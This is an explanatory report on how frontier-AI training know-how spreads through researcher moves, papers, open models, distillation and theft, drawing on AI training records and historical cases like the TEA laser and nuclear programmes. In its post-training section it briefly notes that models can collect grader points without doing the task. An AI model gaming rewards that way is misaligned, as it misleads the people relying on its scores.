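# Researcher Mobility and the Spread of Know-How for Training Frontier AI

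## What training a frontier model takes, and where the know-how is kept

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next fragment of a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a cluster of specialised chips runs the program over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Frontier laboratories train models that perform at or near the best current level; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their know-how, meaning everything they need to know to train a model well, is kept partly in papers, partly in private files and partly in the heads of staff. Any prediction of what leaves with a departing researcher has to start from how the know-how is divided among these three places.

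Frontier laboratories show outsiders little of the work, so the fullest public accounts come from elsewhere. One such account is from Meta, which in May 2022 released OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model that roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta AI announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it was releasing all its notes on the model's development, including the engineers' logbook. The model is long obsolete, but few records since have shown so plainly how engineers get a large run to finish. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) covers current practice. In it, Hugging Face, a company that builds open models, describes how it trained SmolLM3. At 3 billion parameters, SmolLM3 is far smaller than frontier models, but the order of work is much the same.

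### Data, trial runs and extrapolation

Engineers first gather web pages, books and code, remove duplicates, split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and decide how much of each source to include. Cleaning methods are widely published, and open developers release whole datasets. Frontier laboratories generally keep their exact mixtures and filtering code private, but a competent outsider who obtained those files could use them. Engineers need judgment when the published advice fails. Hugging Face began with 25% code in its mixture because a paper recommended it, then cut the share to 10% after scores on English tests fell. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta's team dropped parts of a popular public dataset because they seemed to make training unstable in trials on a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

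Such trials, which engineers call ablations, change one thing in a small or short run and compare the results. They consume most of the computing power that AI laboratories buy, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Trial results can be published, and the open project Marin does so in its *Selected Experiment Reports*, with a one-line conclusion beside many of the entries. Frontier laboratories keep their equivalents internal. If a trial reveals a method that gives better results from the same computing power and the laboratory does not publish it, the method becomes an algorithmic secret, usually recorded in code and internal reports. How to choose what to try next is harder to find in writing. The components of a model interact, no team can test every combination, and Hugging Face warns that flawless trials of irrelevant choices waste as much computing power as sloppy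 trials of important ones.

Then the team has to extrapolate from small runs to a large one. The usual estimate of training cost is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter costs about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the chips work out the correction. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, therefore needed about 2 × 10²³ operations. Scaling laws relate this budget to the settings a team should choose. Hugging Face describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek derived one. Its researchers trained models on budgets from 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, varied the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each correction), and kept the settings whose error came within about 0.25% of the best. If the best learning rate η follows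 a power law, η = aCᵇ, then log η plotted against log C is a straight line, and the team can read off a value for a budget it has never tried.

The procedure is public, but a frontier laboratory may keep private the constants a and b that it fits to its own data and architecture. Published laws can also be wrong. An early one led developers to train very large models on too little text. According to a 2022 correction, GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Results from small models sometimes fail to hold at larger scale, for reasons nobody identifies. In Hugging Face's trials at 1 billion parameters, Muon, a newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model to reduce its errors), beat the standard AdamW once properly tuned. At 3 billion, Muon runs diverged more often, and the team went back to AdamW. A software bug may have been the cause, but the team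 did not confirm it.

### The long run, and the OPT-175B logbook

Pre-training is the main run, in which hundreds or thousands of chips work together for weeks or months. A technical report normally gives the model's size, the optimiser and the planned learning rate, and open developers also give the data. Such reports make the run seem to need no intervention once it has started.

The OPT-175B run went differently. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) provides unofficial minutes of a talk by Susan Zhang, one of the engineers. Five people had about 1,000 chips for three months and needed some 33 days of uninterrupted training. The team spent the first month on about ten false starts. The final run began in November 2021, and its logbook is 114 pages long. According to the reference page *OPT-175B*, the cluster was doing useful work between 52% and 59% of the time. Hardware failures alone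 forced at least 35 manual restarts.

A finished paper would normally leave out three of the team's decisions. One was which saved copy of the model to restart from when training went wrong. Several times the loss, a measure of prediction error that should fall steadily, shot up. The engineers found that they could rescue the run by lowering the learning rate and resuming from an earlier copy. They noticed that as the loss rose, a multiplier that keeps tiny numbers from vanishing in 16-bit arithmetic crashed to zero and the signals in the model's last layer spiked. From this they worked out their own rule for choosing a copy. The multiplier had to be still at 1.0 or more, and the signals had to shrink after that point.

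In another decision, the team replaced GeLU, the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input, with a simpler one called ReLU. The OPT paper mentions only, in half a sentence, that the models use ReLU. A reader could not guess from this that the change came in the middle of a string of stops, restarts and attempted fixes for instability, as Teague's minutes show. The third decision was to replace AdamW during the run with plain stochastic gradient descent, an older and simpler optimiser. Progress stalled, and the team changed back. A rival who knew of that failure could save the days the team lost on it.

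Zhang told the workshop that the team had no formal process for experiments and settled most questions by arguing them out. At the same event, Aakanksha Chowdhery said Google handled sudden jumps in the loss of its own 540-billion-parameter model, PaLM, by going back to a point before the jump and skipping the next few batches of data. The two experienced teams thus used different remedies for similar problems. Both remedies are now published, but engineers still have to choose between them.

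Much of this has since become routine. Foreman's (2026) lecture at Argonne National Laboratory, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, spends about an hour on keeping a run alive, including automatic restarts, and half an hour on getting it started. Anyone can learn from the slides what Meta's engineers worked out on call. New problems still arise. Hugging Face stopped training SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens because the model was doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage, although the loss looked fine. The software had wrongly repeated a random seed across chips, and the fix took a couple of lines of code. The blog post *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* reports an unnamed practitioner's view that new faults of this kind will keep appearing at each new scale. That is hearsay, but it fits both records.

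### Post-training and evaluation

A pre-trained model continues text, and needs post-training to answer questions or finish tasks reliably. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026) describes the older method, in which people rank alternative replies and their rankings guide further training. Models now also attempt large numbers of problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a good score. DeepSeek has published a widely used algorithm for this, GRPO. But much of the labour goes into environments, which are the tasks, tools and automatic graders that produce the scores. Frontier laboratories can keep these private as code. Staff provide the judgement to recognise when a model is collecting points without doing the task, or when something is wrong below the level of the algorithm. As an example of the second problem, the same blog post explains that the software that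 generates a model's attempts and the software that updates its weights can round numbers slightly differently. No user would notice the difference, but it can spoil the training.

Even in evaluation, which looks like the most public stage because many tests are free to download, the way to run the tests is often not public. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on one reading test even when they queried OpenAI's own model, and suspected that the two teams had set up the test differently. Hugging Face found one long-document test so noisy that repeating the same training run with a different random seed changed the results. Laboratories write down their private tests, but mostly not how to judge whether a half-point gain is real.

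### Unwritten and unwritable

Codified knowledge is written down well enough for a competent stranger to use it. It need not be public, so an algorithmic secret in a locked repository still counts. Tacit knowledge is what people use but have not written down or cannot write down. The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) starts from that line.

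Knowledge that people have not written down is different from knowledge they cannot write down. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge-sharing inside organisations, classes the reasons behind design decisions and the memory of past failures as tacit, in Polanyi's term. Yet it attributes the failure to share them to employees being busy, not knowing who would benefit, and having nothing to prompt them. The OPT logbook shows that such knowledge can be written down, because Meta's engineers recorded it as they worked. Most teams publish nothing like it. Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, says in his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

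Other knowledge is hard to write down. When SmolLM3's loss curve turned noisy after a change of software, the Hugging Face team remembered a bug from a few years earlier, in which the software had shuffled documents but not the sequences inside each batch. They checked and found a similar bug. The shuffling problem is easy to describe and is now public, but thinking of it when a noisy curve has dozens of possible causes is a skill that a longer manual would not teach. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions, and that they acquire it by working alongside someone more experienced. Hugging Face similarly says that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year.

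The difference matters to a security officer because knowledge that is merely unwritten can leave in an email, an interview or a stolen logbook once someone puts it into words. Knowledge that is hard to write down leaves with the person who has it. Otherwise, a rival has to develop its own, which takes time and experiment compute (computing power used for trial runs). The boundary between the two kinds of knowledge shifts. Automatic restarts now do some of what Meta's engineers did by hand, and *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* presents evidence that language models can infer unstated rules from experts' decisions and pass them to novices.

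### Five carriers and two claims

Know-how can reach a rival by five routes.

| Carrier | What arrives | What the receiver still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| People | Judgment, and the secrets they remember | Computing power, data, code, sometimes the old colleagues |
| Publications | Methods that worked | The failures, and the reasons for choices |
| Open models | Finished weights and a proven design | Usually the training data and the trial runs |
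| Distillation (training on another model's outputs) | Part of the other model's abilities | A base model, and reinforcement learning of its own |
| Stolen files | Weights, code, internal reports | People able to interpret and extend them |

A great deal of know-how can spread without researchers changing employers, through published designs, released models and model outputs. Moonshot, a Chinese company, started its Kimi K2 model from the published design of DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's Qwen team started its first models from Meta's Llama. Hugging Face says that teams who start this way benefit from years of other people's debugging. According to Epoch AI, a small academic group came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Epoch AI also reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled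 from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its outputs, scored 62.1% on a test of graduate-level science, against 71.5% for R1, and that about 4 billion tokens of output are enough for such training. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though not tenfold, and that it does not replace large-scale reinforcement learning.

The claim that people matter more than all this has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, people carry most of what matters, so a laboratory that cannot hire from the frontier will stay behind it, whatever it reads, downloads or steals. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) leans toward this version. It treats the movement of key individuals as a mechanism of knowledge transfer and traces the lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had itself drawn on Google Brain. Such a lineage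 shows that people moved, but it cannot show that the later models would have failed without them.

*Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier AI knowledge as "highly tacit and fast-moving" and finds productivity gains of 8–13% at firms that hired former students of leading AI scientists. But the firms are listed companies across many industries, and most are users of AI. The gain at a bank or a manufacturer may come from knowledge that any frontier laboratory already has. The broader research on inventors and engineers, reviewed in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), supports learning by hiring, in which firms gain outside technical knowledge through their recruits. That research does not rank hiring against the other four carriers of know-how.

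The weak form holds only that some of the know-how exists nowhere but in people. The OPT and SmolLM3 records make this plausible, since both teams relied on judgment that their own careful documents do not fully convey. That part of the know-how could still be small or easy to relearn. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, Meta's flagship of 2024. This could mean that a few recruits can bring the whole craft with them, or that so much of the craft is now in public code that it hardly matters who is recruited.

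If the strong form is right, a competent team with the full written record and ample computing power, but no experienced recruits, should fail or lag badly. If only the weak form is right, that team should succeed, but late and after repeating some of the original mistakes. Few current AI companies can be used to test this, because the same firm hires from its rivals, reads their papers, downloads open models and trains on other models' outputs, all in the same year.

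## Testing whether people carry what documents cannot: earlier technologies

In some older technologies, it is easier to separate the know-how carried by people from the know-how carried by documents. Some builders had a written description of a device but had never met anyone who had made one. In one case, a government drove experts abroad, so their new country's prospects in their field cannot explain why they left.

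### The TEA laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure laser, or TEA laser. Nobody else had run a gas laser above about half an atmosphere, because at higher pressures the electric discharge that powers it tends to collapse into an arc. The Canadian design used pulses too short for an arc to form. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

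*The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), traced how the design of the TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed staff at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories, including the one that invented the laser. Collins also looked for builders working alone by sending a questionnaire to every British physics department and checking grant applications and citations, but found no other laboratories. Success was easy to judge because a laser either worked or did not.

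Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work. The laboratories that learned to build one had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Two respondents described failed attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built one.

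In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what a visit could convey. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a long lead to the top electrode, but the lead then had too much inductance (opposition to sudden changes in current) for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

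Even people who had built a working laser did not always know which details mattered. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that followed this advice could not make the electrodes. Another British group filed theirs roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

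The study supports the value of personal contact more strongly than the value of hiring. Only four of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped involved a longer stay, such as a fellowship or a student placement. Visits and telephone calls were enough for the other eight. Some of the missing knowledge could have been written down but was kept secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that its articles proved the work had been done but never gave enough detail for anyone to repeat it. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers. An American university group set out to build from it, but first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances. Collins does not count the failed attempts to build from written sources alone, and concedes that a new, experimental field suited his argument unusually well.

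In a similar later case, a group at Moscow State University reported that its sapphire crystals kept vibrating far longer than any in the West. The group's techniques included hanging the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat. Western laboratories could not match the result until a Glasgow group visited Moscow and one of the Russians visited Glasgow.

### Nuclear weapons

*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) reprints an argument by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, and that the world could partly lose the ability if designers stopped practising. American designers told them that a physicist needed about five years of training to become useful. One had tried to put the whole craft into a classified textbook and had given up. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress experience, but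 MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

The early history of Los Alamos, where the United States built the first atomic bombs, supports the same conclusion. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. By mid-1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Much of the extra work was engineering that nuclear physics did not cover, such as moulding high explosive without cracks or bubbles.

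Then other countries tried. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Contact with experienced designers | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None existed | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
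| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No evidence of it |

The Soviet Union, France and China all built atomic bombs without significant contact with anyone who had designed a working one. Britain had that contact and still took longer than the Soviet Union.

The Soviet atomic bomb programme comes close to a test of documents without people. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, supplied a diagram and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, recalled that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had people without the documents. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but they had to leave their written records there and compile a manual from memory. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. They never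 learned to cast the explosive charges to the exact shape, and filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the later programmes had to reinvent much of the craft. All of them took longer than the original project, although their scientists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. This is a good argument that tacit knowledge exists and is hard to acquire. It also implies that the knowledge need not arrive with a recruit, because a state that can pay for enough experiments can develop its own.

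The evidence from within programmes is mixed. Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory founded in 1952, had full access to Los Alamos's documents and to American stocks of uranium and plutonium, but few staff with design experience. Its first three tests, in 1953 and 1954, failed or had disappointing results, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had also deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, and its first two bombs used an untried material. Livermore later tested directly what people could do with documents alone. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory gave three young physicists with no weapons background access only to unclassified information. They produced a credible design but never had to build it, and building had been the hard part elsewhere.

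Iraq is better evidence that people matter. It began its programme in the mid-1970s, searched the literature thoroughly and bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software, but still had no bomb in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a lack of skilled staff, but Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and Iraq never separated enough uranium. The effect of missing know-how is just as hard to isolate in every other row of the table. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a state needs besides the will to build a bomb, including fissile material, processing plants, computing power, money and institutions able to run a large project. A shortage of any of these delays a programme just as missing know-how does.

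### Engineers who changed firms

Patents offer many more cases. Each patent cites earlier ones, so researchers can check whether a firm draws more on a rival's inventions after hiring the rival's engineers.

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, examined citations to important semiconductor patents. Later inventors drew disproportionately on local work only in some regions, above all Silicon Valley. Almeida and Kogut also followed patent holders from firm to firm and found that knowledge stayed more local where engineers moved more between local firms. Because the comparison is between regions, other distinctive features of Silicon Valley could explain part of the result.

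Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. They found that the new employer gained more knowledge from the old one when it relied less on its own past work, when the engineer's expertise was far from its own, and when the engineer worked outside its core technologies. Moves abroad transferred knowledge about as well as moves within a country. A computer simulation, *When do firms learn by hiring*, suggests that established firms learn less because, where existing practices fit together closely, the staff keep steering the firm back to them. By this logic, a laboratory new to a method should gain more from a recruit than a close rival would.

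Citations are an awkward measure of tacit knowledge, though, because a patent is a public document that the new employer could have read anyway. The engineer may have brought unwritten skill, or may only have known which patents were worth reading. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2012), in *Should auld acquaintance be forgot*, studied semiconductor firms between 1980 and 1995 and found that firms that lost engineers became more likely to cite the firms that had hired them. The engineers cannot have carried this knowledge with them, because they had left the firms doing the citing, so the likely explanation is that former colleagues kept in touch. The effect was stronger between distant firms, which had fewer other ways to hear of each other's work.

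Engineers also do not move at random. A firm that has decided to enter a field hires people who know that field, and it would probably have started citing the field's patents even without hiring them.

### Chemists expelled from Germany

On 7 April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, used the order to study what happens when experts move for reasons unrelated to their new country's prospects. They listed 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

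The study compares two groups of technical fields, as the US patent office defines them. In 60 fields, at least one émigré held a US patent. In another 106, other German chemists held patents but no émigré did. American inventors could read German chemists' patents in both groups, so the second group approximates having the documents without the people. Moser and colleagues counted patents by US inventors, excluding the émigrés' own. The average rose from 149 a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigré fields, and from 218 to 249 in the comparison fields.

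The difference between the two increases is about 108 patents per field per year. To refine it, Moser and colleagues estimated an equation of the form

P = βEA + controls + field effect + year effect + error

where P is the number of patents by US inventors in a field in a given year. E is 1 for émigré fields and 0 for the others, and A is 1 after the dismissals and 0 before. The field effect absorbs lasting differences between fields, and the year effect absorbs changes common to all of them. The coefficient β is then the extra patenting that came with the émigrés. With all controls it was 75.4 patents a year, or 31% of the comparison fields' average of 240.9.

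Émigrés could still have chosen fields that were about to grow in America. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, using the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933 to predict the fields in which émigrés would later patent. The chemists had chosen those earlier fields without knowing they would have to leave. The estimated increase was larger, at 71%, possibly because antisemitism kept émigrés out of some of the most promising American fields. When the analysis allows for each field's earlier trend, the estimates are less precise and many of the yearly effects are no longer statistically significant.

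This is the strongest evidence that people matter, but surprisingly, the increase came from inventors new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields. Established American inventors did not become more productive. The émigrés may have taught these newcomers unwritten technique, or may simply have made the subject attractive. The effect was slow, peaking in the 1950s and early 1960s. Moser and colleagues also mention that after Soviet mathematicians arrived in the United States, American mathematicians in the same fields published less, possibly because the two groups competed for journal space and other resources.

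### Liang Mong-song

Many people in the chip industry think one engineer changed the fortunes of two companies. Liang Mong-song, a senior research director at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, left in 2009, taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and joined Samsung itself in 2011. TSMC sued, telling the court that Samsung's manufacturing processes had become increasingly similar to its own. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, having started some months before TSMC began volume production of its equivalent.

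Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2017. SMIC began volume production at 14 nanometres two years later. In a December 2020 resignation letter, Liang, who ultimately stayed, wrote that SMIC had gone from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, which normally takes a decade.

Success at two employers is harder to dismiss as luck than success at one, but both companies had other sources of know-how. Samsung had developed earlier generations jointly with IBM, and SMIC had been working on 14 nanometres with the Belgian research centre Imec since 2015. TSMC had also won a trade-secret case against SMIC in 2009, so stolen documents may have helped SMIC build its earlier capabilities. In his letter, Liang credits more than 2,000 engineers. Both firms recruited him because they had already committed to catching up, and nobody can observe how fast they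 would have progressed without him.

### A checklist for claims about people

These cases suggest three things to look for when someone claims that a departing researcher carried know-how to a rival:

- a comparable group that had the documents but not the people
- a measured outcome, preferably the ability itself
- a reason for the move that had nothing to do with that outcome.

| Evidence | Documents but no people | Measured outcome | Unrelated reason for the move |
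|---|---|---|---|
| TEA laser | Partly: several failed attempts, not counted | Yes: a working laser | Partly: old friendships decided some contacts |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes: the Soviet Union came closest | Yes, but the time taken also depended on fissile material | Mostly no move to explain |
| Engineers' patents | No | Partly: citations to public documents | No |
| Émigré chemists | Roughly: fields without émigrés | Yes: patents by US inventors, though not technique itself | Yes: dismissal by the Nazi government |
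| Liang | No | Partly: dates of new chip generations | No |

This evidence needs some adjustment for AI, where two differences make people less important than they were in the older fields. First, much of the difficulty with lasers and bombs was in physical craft, whereas AI laboratories work mostly in software, which can be copied without a skilled machinist. Second, outsiders can learn more from the finished product. A foreign physicist who heard about Hiroshima learned that a bomb was possible but little about how to make one, while a rival that can query a frontier model can distil it by training its own model on the outputs.

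The Soviet Union, however, counted four years as a success, while an AI laboratory that took four years to re-create a rival's methods would be hopelessly behind. A recruit who saves six months may therefore be very valuable, even if the laboratory would eventually have found the same method.

Outcomes are also harder to measure in AI. Frontier laboratories do not patent their algorithmic secrets, so patent citations would miss most of the know-how that moves between them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* instead relates hiring to company valuations, which are an even less direct measure of technique. Compute for experiments creates the same problem as fissile material did, because a shortage of chips may hold a laboratory back in much the same way as a shortage of people who know what to try.

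## Estimating what one researcher carries out of a frontier laboratory

When a researcher resigns to join a competitor, nobody can rerun history to see what the move cost. Either employer can still make a rough estimate from four questions:

- What does this person know that the rival does not?
- How long will that knowledge stay valuable?
- Would the rival soon get it by another route?
- Can the rival use it?

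*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND Corporation report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists similar properties of a laboratory's methods, including how complex a method is, how many staff need it, whether outsiders can detect it, and how long it stays useful. The report does not put a price on losing any particular method, so the procedure below calculates that price only from stated assumptions.

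### What the person knows

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What one person can carry | Other routes to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that fits in a sentence | A new way of training works | All of it | Rumour, a paper, the product itself |
| A recipe | The data mixture, settings and code that make it work | An outline and a few numbers | Papers, open models, stolen files |
| A record of failures | Changes that helped in small trials and hurt in large ones | The main lessons | Few, apart from stolen logs |
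| Judgment | Which of ten proposed trials deserves the computing power | Most of it | None that delivers it ready-made |

Short facts are the hardest for a laboratory to keep secret. At a March 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Experts at RAND's workshop likewise thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Someone who only heard such a fact in a meeting can pass it on as well as its inventor can.

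A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody memorises. A researcher who takes no files therefore brings only an outline of the recipe, and their new colleagues have to rebuild the rest.

Exit interviewers can easily overlook what a researcher knows about failed methods. Methods that work usually appear in products eventually, where rivals can look for signs of them. Rivals can't learn about failed methods this way, and few laboratories publish logbooks as Meta did, so hiring a researcher may be their only way to find out short of theft.

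Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) puts judgment first among the things that sought-after researchers bring beyond papers and code, ahead of experience with enormous experiments and the ability to attract other scientists. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, explains how judgment saves money. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result need not run it, and can use the computing power for trials whose results are uncertain. Good judgment therefore works like extra compute for experiments, and it remains useful when methods change.

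### How long a secret lasts

A method stops being worth taking when something better replaces it or when a rival finds it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this can take from weeks to years. That range is too wide to settle an argument about garden leave, the paid period in which a former employee may not start work for a competitor.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the safety organisation Redwood Research, a forerunner called Q* had existed since at least November 2023, so the fact that this training worked stayed private for about ten months. An OpenAI researcher who joined a rival in March 2024 could have revealed that fact six months before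 the release. By October, a researcher making the same move could have added only the details of the method, which other laboratories were already working out. Epoch AI reports that several of them released reasoning models within months, and repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

Buck and Anders also heard that OpenAI had wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the secret. If so, an employer can badly underestimate the value of its own secret, so a security officer should not rely only on the research team's opinion of what a departing colleague knows.

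The case of Chinchilla, the 2022 correction to the early scaling law, points the other way, because staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the result before DeepMind published it. A researcher who moved among those three companies would have brought nothing new on this point, but could have stopped a company new to the field from training a huge model on far too little text.

Buck and Anders think OpenAI's staff learned long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not be enough for massive gains. A rival without that knowledge might have spent a large budget on this approach.

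*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an account of a Financial Times report, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers. This suggests that DeepMind's managers expected the papers to lose much of their competitive value within six months, though they may have chosen that length because it is a convenient round number.

Competition is probably shortening some of these periods. OpenAI finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing the model. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model one month after staff began using it, though it did not release the model. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap between the best closed models and open ones is shrinking. Buck and Anders expect insiders' lead to shrink too, at first. But if one company uses AI to speed up its research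 and pulls well ahead, it will face less pressure to release its best models, and its staff could then know far more than anyone outside.

### The 2.5-month estimate

The Redwood post, from May 2026, also contains the only available numerical estimate of an insider's overall advantage. Buck wrote that a job at a frontier laboratory, with all its private information, seemed as useful as a crystal ball showing what Buck would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. Laboratory staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median answer, but nobody has done a proper survey.

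Buck was asking about information that helps make AI safe, not about the head start that a recruit gives a rival. For safety, the post ranks technical advances as the least important kind of inside knowledge, because what researchers know about misalignment seldom depends on settings or model design. It puts more weight on how companies train a model's character and how they respond to signs of trouble, whereas a competitor would rank technical advances above both.

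The estimate also uses Buck as its baseline, an unusually well-informed outsider who constantly talks to laboratory staff and hears rumours. Most people would therefore learn more from the job than Buck would. Buck guesses that a technical employee closes more than half, but not all, of the knowledge gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. An estimate of what a departing employee knows should therefore be based on the projects that person could see rather than on all of the employer's secrets.

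### Would the rival catch up anyway?

Epoch AI counts researchers' moves between laboratories, along with gossip and reverse engineering, as spillovers, or ways that one laboratory's discoveries help another. In an April 2026 essay, it concludes that spillovers probably cannot make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power.

Part of the argument is that spillovers run both ways. Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but others move from poorer laboratories and universities to richer ones, and the richest laboratories read everyone else's papers. Copying also takes time, because even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. Economists have also measured modest spillovers in other industries. In one estimate, a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other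 firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%.

Epoch AI's cases show how much can spread without anyone being recruited. A short fact about what works can evidently save a capable team a lot of searching. The academics who nearly matched AlphaFold 2 knew its general design, but not the detailed architecture, the loss functions or the training techniques. Their model, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, with perhaps half the computing power. The ten-point gap may roughly indicate how much the missing details mattered, although the difference in computing power accounts for some of it. For reasoning models, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

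Spending on experiments is harder to interpret. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that spillovers do not save them the cost of working things out themselves. The spending could mean that the important know-how stays in people's heads, but it could equally mean that the two companies are doing original research, or that any new model needs fresh trials because its data and design have changed.

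The best case for skill begins with rivals that have similar budgets, where a tenfold gap does not come into it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated an equation of the form

Y = a + b log C + time effect + developer effect + model effect

where Y is a transformed score on a broad test called MMLU-Pro and C is training compute. The time effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect captures what one company gets from a given amount of computing power beyond what others get from it, and the model effect is whatever remains. The differences between developers were large. Microsoft's models, many of them small, made about 60 times better use of computing power than those of minor developers.

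At the frontier, though, computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance. The best model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power as the best model at the start, while shared progress in methods contributed a factor of 7.5. This is strong evidence that a few brilliant recruits could not bring a laboratory with few chips to the frontier. It is much less informative about two laboratories with equally large clusters, where factors other than computing power determine which is ahead.

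The developer effect mixes skill with private data, engineering and the use of larger models as teachers, so it doesn't isolate what people carry in their heads. Mertens and colleagues calculate training compute (C) as 6ND, which leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so a small model that learned from a big one looks very efficient. DeepSeek, which has a reputation for efficiency, came out at only 2.3 times as efficient as minor developers. Within the same company, efficiency differed by a factor of about 41 between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, so an employer that hires from an efficient company may get someone who worked on one of its inefficient models.

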